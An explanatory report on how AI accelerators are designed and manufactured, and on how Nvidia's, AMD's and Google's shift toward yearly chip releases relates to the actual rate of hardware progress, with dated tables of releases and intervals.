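# Yearly AI Accelerator Releases and the Rate of Hardware Progress

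## How an AI chip is designed, made and improved

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. Nvidia used to release a new generation about every two years and now aims for one every year. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also been releasing their own chips more often. How fast the hardware improves depends on how much each generation gains as well as how often one is released.

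Some chip generations introduce a new architecture, with reworked compute units and internal organisation. Others are refreshes, which keep the earlier architecture but change the memory, power, number formats or number of active units. Companies sell both as new products, so the number of launches overstates the number of new architectures.

### The parts of an accelerator

A die is one piece of silicon. A product sold as one chip is usually a package, which holds one or more dies and often memory. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes a typical package, the company's in-house MTIA 300, which has one compute die, two networking dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the compute die. The compute die is a grid of processing elements, each with a matrix multiplication unit, and it includes spare elements so that Meta can still use dies with small defects.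 Meta calls the compute and networking dies chiplets, the industry's word for small dies that designers can combine in a package and reuse across products.

Memory speed can matter as much as arithmetic speed. Meta considers HBM bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out of that memory, the most important factor in running a trained generative model.

A number format specifies how many bits a chip uses for each value and how those bits are laid out. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. With fewer bits, a chip can do more operations per second, but with less precision. The MTIA 450 is six times as fast in a 4-bit format called MX4 as it is in 16-bit arithmetic. Advertised gains can therefore mislead when they compare chips using different formats. Meta advertises 25 times more computing power from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but that figure compares 8-bit arithmetic on the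 older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one.

Companies now also design whole racks. In a rack-scale system, fast links let dozens of accelerators work as one machine. Meta's version joins 72 MTIA 400 chips.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre class of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. The nanometre figures are no longer measurements; WikiChip's *Semiconductor fabrication process* calls recent node names marketing names. A new node brings fairly modest benefits. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the A14 node, due in volume in 2028, would run 10% to 15% faster than the current N2 node at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and fit close to 20% more circuitry into the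 same area. When a company makes successive chips on one node or a minor variant of it, the process is fixed, and any gain has to come from something other than better transistors.

### From specification to tape-out

Design begins with architecture, when engineers write down what the chip has to do and how fast. They then usually build a first model of it in an ordinary programming language such as C++, according to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026). In the next stage, logic design, the team describes the circuit in a hardware description language at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies the values the circuit stores and how they change with each clock tick.

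Physical design turns this text into a drawing of the chip. Software first converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers then decide where the large blocks go, place the gates, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. The last step, after a final round of checks, is the tape-out, in which the company hands the finished layout to the factory so that the masks for printing it can be made.

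Verification checks that the design does what the specification requires. It is nominally a step between logic design and physical design, but *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats it as spanning the whole design flow, because a defect found at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The worst case is a change to the RTL just before tape-out, which forces engineers to redo part of the layout and may introduce new bugs.

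*Design Conductor*, by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), says that a new leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. They present these figures as common knowledge, and their company, Verkor, develops an AI agent meant to do the job faster, so they have some interest in high figures. But people who design accelerators the usual way give similar timelines. Olivia Wu, who led the design of Meta's first accelerator, said that a development cycle usually lasts one and a half to two years and can last four (Meta, 2023). Meta later wrote that hardware often reaches production two years after its designers made their assumptions about what it would run (Meta, 2026).

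Verification takes the largest share of project time, roughly half according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants. That would be 9 to 18 months of an 18- to 36-month project, though much of it overlaps with other work. Teams repeatedly move back and forth between architecture, logic design and physical design, so a separate figure for each would mean little.

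### From masks to racks

A mask is a master template for one layer of the chip. The factory (a "fab") coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, shines light through the mask, and etches or treats the areas the pattern leaves exposed. It then repeats this cycle for the next layer. According to IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture*, a wafer of advanced logic chips may go through the cycle 80 times or more.

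Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, published before 7-nanometre production began, has some of the most detailed public figures on how long masks and chips take to make. In a survey of mask makers, producing and shipping one mask took about 7 days for the 28-nanometre node and about 13 days for the 16- and 20-nanometre nodes, and was expected to take 9.5 days for 10 and 7 nanometres. In the fab, each mask layer took 1 to 1.5 days on average. A 28-nanometre chip with 40 to 50 layers needed roughly 40 days, and a 7-nanometre chip with 80 to 85 layers would need 80 to 85 days.

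Wafers spend most of that time waiting. They travel in lots of about 25 through 600 to 1,000 steps or more, and each lot must wait at a step until all its wafers are done. Busy fabs have longer queues. Semiconductor Engineering explains the total with Little's law, under which the time an item spends in a system equals the number of items inside divided by the rate at which new ones enter. A fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month takes three months to finish each one.

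Other estimates are similar or higher. An article on EMSNow, an electronics-manufacturing news site, gives about 12 weeks for an average wafer, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes and up to 26 weeks for a finished chip. The longest of these times leave about six weeks for packaging and testing. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* reports four to six months for fabrication and packaging together at TSMC in early 2026.

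Packaging used to be a fairly minor last step. For accelerators, it now means joining several dies and stacks of HBM with very fine connections. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* describes it as another bottleneck. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so it has to ship even the chips it makes in Arizona to Taiwan.

Engineers then test the first manufactured chips and usually find something wrong. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster reported that only 5% of survey respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Foster warns against blaming any single cause, and the survey covers many kinds of chip besides accelerators. Still, if most designs need at least one more tape-out, they go through the fab at least twice. In a two-year project, two full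 passes of four to six months each leave only 12 to 16 months for everything else.

Once working chips are in boards and racks, engineers test them with the cooling, network and software. Meta doesn't say how long this step takes, but it says it shortens it by making the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 fit the same chassis, rack and network. By March 2026, the MTIA 400 had passed its laboratory tests and was on its way to the data centres. Volume shipment follows as the factory learns to make the chip with fewer defects, which EMSNow estimates takes around 24 weeks.

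Customers also have to reserve manufacturing capacity. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers commit to it about six months before manufacturing starts, and so up to a year before delivery. A company that wants volume production soon after its first samples pass their tests would have to pay for wafers around the time of tape-out, before it has a working chip.

### Design time and release interval

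Design time runs from the start of work on a chip to its first volume shipment, while the release interval is the time between one generation and the next. The release interval can be much shorter than the design time when work on several generations overlaps. Meta needs about two years to take a chip from its first assumptions to production, but says it can ship a new one roughly every six months. The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* mistakenly reported this interval as a six-month development cycle.

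Little's law applies to chip designs as well as wafers. If each chip takes two years to design and a new one comes out every half year, about four must be in progress at any time. A shorter release interval therefore doesn't require faster design work. A company can instead run more projects at once with staggered teams, or reuse chiplets so that each project is smaller.

The interval between releases also depends on which event counts as the release. A company can announce a chip long before the first customer receives one, and volume shipments begin later still. An interval is meaningful only if the same event marks the release of both chips.

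### Gain, interval and yearly growth

One identity connects release intervals to the rate of progress:

yearly growth factor = (gain per generation)^(1 / release interval in years)

A company that doubles performance every two years improves it by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, each year. This is 41% annual growth rather than 50%, because the second year's improvement builds on the first year's. If the company switches to yearly releases and each new chip is 1.41 times as fast as the last, it launches chips twice as often but performance grows at the same rate. Growth rises to 100% a year only if each yearly release doubles performance. Over four years, performance grows by a factor of 4 in the first two cases and 16 in the third.

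Progress can slow even when chips are released more often. If each yearly chip improves on the last by 30%, growth is 30% a year, well below the old 41%.

The measured rate of progress depends as much on which dates are used as on the gain from each chip to the next. Suppose a company announces a chip every year, each twice as fast as the last, but volume shipments come 18 months apart. Chip speed then grows 100% a year by announcement date and about 59% a year by volume shipment date.

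The trend rate is the average yearly growth of a stated measure over several generations of chips. One calculates it by multiplying the gains from each generation and converting the total to a yearly rate over the whole period. HBM bandwidth in Meta's recent chips rises by 51% from the MTIA 300 to the 400, doubles with the 450 and rises by another 50% with the 500, for a total factor of about 4.5. Meta says this takes less than two years, so the trend rate is above 112% a year if the last two chips arrive in 2027 as planned. The rate of hardware progress depends on the measure used. The same calculation for computing power would give a far higher rate, partly because the number format changes.

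### Why existing factories matter

The chip industry can supply more computing power by making more chips or better ones. Making more eventually requires new fabs, which are slow to bring into production. Wei told investors on TSMC's April 2026 call that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". He was answering a question about a possible rival, Elon Musk's Terafab project, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But TSMC's own schedule supports his point, since the building for its second Arizona fab was already complete and volume production was still more than a year away. *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a fact sheet from the American semiconductor trade association SIA, gives a shorter construction time of 18 to 24 months, but this is an average for fabs in general.

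TSMC is expanding nonetheless, with nearly 20 fab projects under way, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). New 3-nanometre plants in the Taiwanese city of Tainan are due to start production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. In the meantime, the company is converting some 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and Wei has joked to customers that he has no more wafers to share.

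Better chips can arrive sooner than new chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers how AI systems might speed up their own development, describes one loop in which AI improves chip technology and another in which AI and robots produce more chips. It puts the delay at many months for the first, to fit new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and at years for the second, because new factories must be built. The first loop includes research on manufacturing itself, at companies such as TSMC. Changing only the chip design, while keeping the same manufacturing process, should be quicker because the factory doesn't need to be refitted. If AI systems could do much of that design work, they could improve the hardware they run on without waiting for construction, though each new design would still take months to manufacture.

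With wafers this scarce, a design that does twice the work on the same area of silicon adds as much computing power as a second fab of the same size. But a package that does twice the work by holding twice as many dies uses twice the wafers, so it adds nothing to total computing power while the fabs are full.

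## Nvidia's yearly data-centre GPU releases

Nvidia launched its Ampere architecture in May 2020 with the A100 as its flagship data-centre GPU, followed by Hopper with the H100 in March 2022 and Blackwell with the B200 in March 2024. New architectures usually came two years apart in this period, though the A100 had come three years after its predecessor, the V100.

### The move to a yearly schedule

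The first public sign of a faster release schedule was a slide in an October 2023 investor presentation. *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (The Next Platform, 2026) reports that Nvidia had kept its roadmaps mostly private for some years, and began publishing them again because buyers of AI systems had to arrange money, land, power and cooling well ahead of the chips. The slide placed a GPU called the B100 in 2024 and one called the X100 in 2025, which suggested a new architecture every year. The Next Platform said at the time that the X might only be a placeholder. Nvidia's GPU for 2025 was another Blackwell chip, and the next architecture, Rubin, followed in 2026.

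Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then its chief executive, officially announced the yearly schedule on the company's May 2024 earnings call, saying that another chip would follow Blackwell and that Nvidia was now on a "one-year rhythm". He used the phrase again in June at Computex, a trade show in Taipei, where he presented a roadmap with Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, he added an architecture called Feynman for 2028.

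The schedule covers more than GPUs. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, NVIDIA described an "annual product cadence" across computing, networking, systems and software. A late network switch or rack can therefore delay a yearly release even when the GPU is ready.

### What Nvidia released, and when

In the dates below, "announced" means the formal launch of a product, or its first appearance on a roadmap if Nvidia has not yet launched it. "First shipment" means the first production shipment, excluding samples. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales, so "volume shipment" means the first quarter in which its statements show the chip selling in bulk, for instance because it outsold its predecessor or brought in many billions of dollars. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its first quarter runs roughly from February to April.

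| Product | Announced | First shipment | Volume shipment | TSMC process node | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | By May 2020 | May–July 2020 | 7 nm | New architecture (Ampere) |
| H100 | March 2022 | Aug–Oct 2022 | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | 4N (5 nm class) | New architecture (Hopper) |
| H200 | Nov 2023 | May–July 2024 | Aug–Oct 2024 | 4N (5 nm class) | Refresh |
| B200/GB200 | March 2024 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 4NP (5 nm class) | New architecture (Blackwell) |
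| B300/GB300 | March 2025 | July 2025 | Aug–Oct 2025 | 4NP (5 nm class) | Refresh |
| Rubin | Jan 2026 (on roadmap June 2024) | Aug 2026 | Aug–Oct 2026 | 3 nm class | New architecture |
| Rubin Ultra | On roadmap June 2024 | Planned for 2027 | – | 3 nm class (expected) | Refresh |
| Feynman | On roadmap March 2025 | Planned for 2028 | – | 2 nm or smaller (expected) | New architecture |

The names with a G refer to products that combine the GPU with Grace, a processor that Nvidia designed. Vera Rubin likewise pairs the Rubin GPU with a processor called Vera.

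Some of these dates are firmer than others. The A100 was already in full production when Huang presented it. The H100's date can be checked against VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, which describes Hopper as "in its 13th quarter". Counting back puts its first quarter at August to October 2022. For the B300, Wccftech's *nvidia confirms rubin chips already in fab* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying in late August 2025 that factories had switched over in the preceding weeks and that full production was under way.

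However, "full production" is a poor guide to when customers receive a product. Huang said in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production, but production shipments began seven months later. The earnings release from NVIDIA (2026) for the quarter to July is also inconsistent, with Rubin "now in full production" in Huang's statement but "ramping into full production" in the list of highlights.

### Three measures of the interval

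The table below shows the months between consecutive products. Where Nvidia gave only a quarter, the count uses the middle of that quarter as the date.

| From | To | By announcement | By first shipment | By volume shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | H100 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| H100 | H200 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| H200 | B200 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| B200 | B300 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| B300 | Rubin | 10 | 13 | 12 |

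Rubin came four releases after the H100. The gap between them was 46 months by announcement, 47 by first shipment and 45 by volume shipment. By any of these dates, Nvidia averaged a little under a year per release, so its claim to a yearly schedule is true on average.

Nvidia's yearly pattern holds less well between individual releases. The H200 is the main exception. Nvidia announced it 20 months after the H100 and only four months before the B200, and the H200 and B200 reached volume shipment one quarter apart. For most of 2023 and early 2024, customers could buy nothing newer than the H100, and then two products arrived almost together. Only the last two steps, from the B200 to the B300 and from the B300 to Rubin, look like a yearly schedule. The gap between announcements shrank slightly, from a year to ten months, while the gap between first shipments grew from seven months to thirteen.

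Announcements have also become less useful for dating chips, because Nvidia now names them so early. It put Rubin on a public roadmap less than three months after launching the B200. Rubin's first production shipment came 26 months after that roadmap announcement, whereas the A100 had no gap between announcement and first production shipment. The gap for Feynman will be about three years if it arrives in 2028. Roadmap entries state what Nvidia intends to release, so comparing their dates doesn't show how quickly it delivered the chips. Customers still have good reason to want the notice, since Huang told analysts on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that land, power and buildings often have to be secured two or three years ahead.

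### A new architecture every two years

Nvidia is commonly said to release a new architecture about every two years and an updated version in between. The dates fit this fairly well. Measured by announcement, Ampere to Hopper took 22 months, Hopper to Blackwell 24, and Blackwell to Rubin 22, which shows no sign of acceleration.

The same steps took 28, 27 and 20 months by first shipment, and 30, 24 and 21 by volume shipment. The last step looks faster mostly because Blackwell was late. Huang had told investors in May 2024 to expect Blackwell production shipments in the quarter to July, but they began two quarters after that. If Blackwell had met this schedule, the gap from Hopper would have been about 21 months and the gap to Rubin about 26, which would look like a slowdown. Averaging the two steps from Hopper to Rubin removes the effect of the delay and gives between 22 and 24 months on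 every measure.

Nvidia still releases a new architecture about every two years, but it now adds a product in between. This practice is only partly new. In November 2020, six months after the A100, Nvidia released a version with twice the memory. It kept the name A100 and distinguished the two by capacity, 40 or 80 gigabytes. The H200 similarly combined the H100's GPU with more and faster memory, but it got a new number and a place on the roadmap. If Nvidia had called the 80-gigabyte A100 an A200, people might have dated the faster schedule to 2020.

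The refreshes now change more than the memory. The B300 also raised 4-bit arithmetic speed from 10 to 15 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second), according to The Next Platform. Rubin Ultra is to have four GPU dies in a package instead of Rubin's two, which doubles the planned speed to 100 petaflops. It is still a refresh because it keeps Rubin's architecture, but it is much harder to engineer than a memory swap because the package has to hold 16 stacks of HBM as well as the extra dies.

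A new architecture also doesn't imply a new manufacturing process. Nvidia made all four data-centre flagships it introduced between early 2022 and the end of 2025, the H100, H200, B200 and B300, on 4N and 4NP, two closely related versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre class. The process stayed effectively the same even though the H100 and B200 introduced new architectures. Rubin then moved to the 3-nanometre class. The Next Platform expects Feynman to use 2 nanometres or smaller, but this is its own inference. The only details it had from Nvidia were that the chip would stack dies on top of one another and use custom HBM.

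The pattern also becomes less regular further out. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a variant for handling very long inputs to a model, and planned to deliver it at the end of 2026. By GTC in March 2026 it was no longer on the roadmap. Chips built on technology from Groq, a company that designs accelerators for fast inference (running trained models), had roughly taken its place, and the roadmap also includes a new one of these each year. Then in November 2026 Nvidia announced the Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific simulation planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) suggests that it may use four dies, as Rubin Ultra does, because it has over 50,000 cores compared with Rubin's 28,672. If both plans hold, Nvidia will release another Rubin GPU in the same year as Feynman.

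### Blackwell's delays

Blackwell was delayed twice, first by a problem with the chip and then by problems with the rack. In August 2024 Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the Blackwell GPU's masks to improve its yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Huang said in October that the chip had functioned but that a design flaw had kept the yield low, and that the flaw was Nvidia's fault, not TSMC's. Production shipments were delayed by about two quarters, which is close to the four to six months that a leading-edge chip takes to go through fabrication and packaging once. A fault that needs new masks can therefore cause a long delay even when the correction itself is small. A company on a two-year schedule might absorb a delay of this length, but it takes up half the time between releases on a one-year schedule.

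Once Blackwell started shipping, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from it in the quarter to January 2025. But the server makers that buy Nvidia's boards and assemble them into racks had problems with the GB200 NVL72, the first Nvidia system to link 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled cabinet. (For part of 2025 Nvidia counted dies instead of packages, so some sources from that year use "NVL144" for what it now calls an NVL72 rack.) The Information reported in November 2024 that the racks were overheating and that Nvidia had asked its suppliers to change the design several times. In January 2025 it reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut or postponed some orders. In May 2025 the Financial Times also reported leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, which the suppliers had largely fixed by then.

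Nvidia has since more or less conceded this. Huang said on the August 2026 call that the first generation had been "very challenging" and that Nvidia had needed to reinvent its whole supply chain for it. The volume shipment date in the first table therefore makes Blackwell look earlier than it was for customers who wanted full racks, because they had to wait some months longer for working machines.

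The B300 rollout went much more smoothly. Kress attributed this to the architecture, software and physical footprint that the B300 shared with the GB200, which let cloud companies build the new racks without changing much around them. According to the remarks in Wccftech, output in August 2025 was "back at full speed" at about 1,000 racks a week, or some 72,000 GPUs. The word "back" suggests that even this changeover slowed production a little.

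### Rubin's first shipments

Rubin kept to its schedule. In August 2025 NVIDIA said that Rubin and the five other chips of its platform were in the fab and that volume production would begin in 2026. Kress told analysts in August 2026 that production shipments of Vera Rubin had begun early that month, although news reports in July had still given autumn as the start date. About a year therefore passed between the first chips being in the fab and the first production shipments. Processing a wafer takes far less time than that, so most of the year must have gone on testing and on preparing the racks and supply.

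By 26 August, Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. The best figure so far for volume comes from Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October, published on 17 November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Kress, who presented the results as interim chief executive after Huang resigned a few days earlier, called Rubin the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history.

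In dollars, Rubin started faster than Blackwell, whose first quarter brought in a little over half as much. But Nvidia's total revenue had roughly tripled in between, and its systems keep getting more expensive, which inflates comparisons in dollars. As a share of data-centre revenue, Rubin started more slowly. Blackwell made up about 31% in its first quarter of production shipments, while Rubin made up about 18%, slightly below the 20% that Kress had forecast in August.

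Nvidia did not give a number of chips or racks, but it estimates that Vera Rubin could bring in about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt of data-centre power. At that rate, $20 billion of sales would fill roughly half a gigawatt. The estimate assumes that a customer buys everything Nvidia offers, including several kinds of networking and the Groq chips, so customers who bought less would get more gigawatts for the same money. For comparison, the first stage of an Ohio campus where Nvidia is securing space for OpenAI is meant to support 4.25 gigawatts.

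Nvidia also says that its largest cloud customers got Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. This is Nvidia's own account, but it is plausible because Blackwell introduced a new architecture and a new kind of rack together, while Rubin changed the chips and kept most of the rack. Rubin uses the same basic rack design, called Oberon, with the same number of GPU packages, 72. Huang described it as the third generation of that system.

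Supply now limits Rubin more than its release date does. Kress said in August that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, and that growth in sales to the biggest cloud companies would pick up as more Vera Rubin systems became available. Older chips fill the gap. More than 80% of data-centre revenue in Rubin's first quarter came from other products, including $2.4 billion of Hopper products for China, four years after the H100 first shipped. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) also reports that, according to Kress, customers renewing long rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original price. A yearly release adds a new product at the top of Nvidia's range, but customers don't necessarily replace their hardware every year, and the new chip may not make up most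 of that year's shipments.

### The Kyber rack and the 2027 release

The next test is Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia planned to put in a new rack called Kyber, with 144 GPU packages compared with 72 in Oberon. Linking more GPUs helps with models too big for a smaller group. To fit the extra GPUs, Kyber stands the boards upright and plugs them into a midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the thousands of copper cables inside an Oberon rack.

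On 5 July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said in a thread on X that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028 because its midplane was still hard to manufacture. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket* quotes the thread and describes the delay as a year, while The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* puts it at more than twelve months. Nvidia had shown the rack on stage at GTC a few months earlier.

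SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had cancelled its stopgap, the NVL72x2, which joined two existing racks back to back to approximate a Kyber. Cloud companies had objected to its awkward layout and the work of running it. A still larger system, the NVL576, which links eight racks by optical connections, would probably be late too or appear only in small numbers. That would leave Nvidia without a "proven solution to expand the scale-up world size for Rubin Ultra", the firm said, referring to the number of GPUs on one set of fast links. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) describes this as having no proven way to take Rubin Ultra beyond the current Oberon rack.

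Nvidia denied that there was a delay. *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported two days later that the company said its "chip roadmap is intact". But the SemiAnalysis report was about a circuit board in a rack. Even if all of it were true, Rubin Ultra could reach customers on time in 2027, in racks of 72, and the chip roadmap would be intact. Suppliers in Taiwan seem to have taken a similar view. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought a Kyber delay unlikely to alter the chip roadmap.

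The reply left open when Kyber will ship, which rack Rubin Ultra will use until then, and whether anything will replace the cancelled stopgap. Later statements haven't settled these questions. In mid-July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin and the company repeated that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that he didn't address the reported delay. Kress mentioned neither Kyber nor Rubin Ultra in her prepared remarks on the August call. In November she said the roadmap was "on track", and NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes her praising Nvidia's "market-leading multi-year roadmap" without discussing any product on it.

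All the July coverage traces back to one SemiAnalysis thread, so the delay is reported but not established. It still seems more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis gave a specific cause and Nvidia did not answer with a firm date for Kyber. If the delay is real, the interval to Nvidia's next release depends on whether one counts the chip or the rack. The Rubin Ultra chip would come about a year after Rubin, as promised, but the first 144-GPU rack would not come until 2028, the same year as Feynman. For at least its first months, Rubin Ultra would ship in a rack that dates from Blackwell.

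### AMD's yearly schedule

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data-centre GPUs, also announced a yearly schedule at Computex in June 2024. It announced the MI300X in December 2023, the MI325X ten months later in October 2024, and the MI350 series eight months after that in June 2025. The MI325X was a refresh with more memory, while the MI350 series had a new architecture. AMD then planned another new architecture, the MI400 series, for 2026 and the MI500 series for 2027. On paper, this schedule is more ambitious than Nvidia's because it has new architectures in 2025 and 2026 with no refresh between them. AMD also planned to release the 2026 generation with Helios, its first rack to link 72 of its GPUs. This meant introducing a new architecture and a new kind of rack in the same year, as Nvidia had done with Blackwell.

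## Release intervals of chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. They mostly rent the chips out or run their own services on them, so there is often no sale date to use as the release date. For Google and Amazon, the closest equivalent to volume shipment is general availability, when any cloud customer can rent the chip on normal terms. This usually follows a preview, when the company offers the chip with fewer guarantees. Microsoft and Meta use their chips mostly in-house, so the best date is when they say the chips are running in a data centre.

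A company can start using its own chip well before making it generally available. Google trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, before all cloud customers could rent it. When Google made Trillium generally available in December 2024, it said the first large batches would reach some of its biggest cloud customers that week, so the general availability date marks the start of large-scale outside use.

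### Google's TPUs from 2016 to 2026

In the table below, the availability dates for the v3, Trillium and Ironwood come from Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. Most of the other dates come from Google's launch announcements.

| Chip | Announced | Generally available | Process node | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | May 2016 | Never (internal use from 2015) | 28 nm | Inference |
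| TPU v2 | May 2017 | 2018 | 16 nm | Training and inference |
| TPU v3 | May 2018 | Jan 2019 | 16 nm | Training and inference |
| TPU v4 | May 2021 | Late 2022 | 7 nm | Large-scale training |
| TPU v5e | Aug 2023 | Nov 2023 | Not published | Cheaper training and inference |
| TPU v5p | Dec 2023 | April 2024 | Not published | Large-scale training |
| Trillium (v6e) | May 2024 | Dec 2024 | Not published | Training and inference |
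| Ironwood (v7) | April 2025 | March 2026 | Not published | Inference and large-scale training |
| TPU 8t | April 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 | 3 nm or 2 nm class (reports differ) | Large-scale training |
| TPU 8i | April 2026 | Not by mid-November 2026 | 3 nm or 2 nm class (reports differ) | Inference |

The process node of Google's newest chips is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* says both use TSMC's 3-nanometre-class process, while heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says at least the compute dies are "apparently" 2-nanometre. Without knowing the node, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over Ironwood came from better transistors.

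The next table gives the months between generations, using the v5e as the start of the fifth.

| From | To | By announcement | By general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v2 | 12 | – |
| v2 | v3 | 12 | Under 12 |
| v3 | v4 | 36 | About 45 |
| v4 | v5e | 27 | About 13 |
| v5e | Trillium | 9 | 13 |
| Trillium | Ironwood | 11 | 15 |
| Ironwood | 8t and 8i | 12 | More than 7 so far |

Google announced its first three TPU generations in two years, the v4 three years later, and the v5e more than two years after that. Since 2023 it has announced a generation roughly every year. The speed-up was therefore largely over by 2024, two years before Google released two chips at once. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, writes that Google went from a two-year cadence to two processors in one year, but the announcement dates don't show a two-year cadence. Peddie also writes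 that Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure, expects the pace to increase.

Announcement dates also make Google's recent record look better than it is, because Google now announces chips earlier in their life. It had used the v1 for about a year before announcing it, and it was running the v4 in its data centres in 2020 but did not announce it until 2021. It announced its more recent chips before they were generally available, by under three months for the v5e, seven for Trillium and nearly twelve for Ironwood.

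The release notes list Ironwood as a preview on 24 November 2025 and as generally available on 31 March 2026. Other sources suggest an earlier date. An older version of Google's product page, Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)*, gave the last quarter of 2025 as the expected date, and Google's *TPU history report* puts general availability in late 2025. Techzine's *Google launches long-awaited Ironwood TPU for AI inferencing* and Constellation Research's *Google Cloud's Ironwood ready for general availability* covered a launch that November. Using the November date shortens the interval after Trillium from 15 months to 11. Large customers may well have had Ironwood before general availability under private agreements, since Google had promised Anthropic access to as many as a million TPUs.

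The eighth generation has not reached general availability either. In April, Vahdat promised in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips would be available "later this year". Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed them as "coming soon" in mid-November. If Google releases them by the end of the year, the interval after Ironwood will be at most nine months. That would look like a sharp acceleration, but part of it would be due to Ironwood being late. The two generations after Trillium would have taken about 24 months, or a year each.

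A chip can also become available long before the large systems built from it. Google made the v3 generally available in January 2019, but it didn't do the same for the v3 pod, a cluster that joins many of the chips over dedicated links, until December. Someone training a model too large for a small group of chips would date the v3's release almost a year later than someone who needed only a few.

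### Several chips in one generation

Google's "two processors in one year" both belong to the eighth generation. TPU 8t is for training and has more arithmetic power, while TPU 8i is for inference and has more memory bandwidth. Google added TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max on 9 November 2026. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counted four new TPU systems in a single year.

Even with correct dates, the average interval between releases depends heavily on what one counts. From August 2023 to April 2026, Google announced four generations, about 11 months apart on average. Those generations contained six chips (v5e, v5p, Trillium, Ironwood, 8t and 8i), about six months apart on average. With the two November products, there are eight, and the average is five and a half months.

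The two November products are mostly new arrangements of existing silicon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but replaces Google's Arm-based host processors with AMD's and adopts the network layout of the 8i, which needs fewer hops between distant chips. The 8tx is meant for governments and regulated companies that must keep data and model weights isolated even while the chip is processing them. The 8i Max, meant for work with very long inputs, doubles the computing power of a package by putting two 8i chips in it. Google gave no prices or shipping dates for either product.

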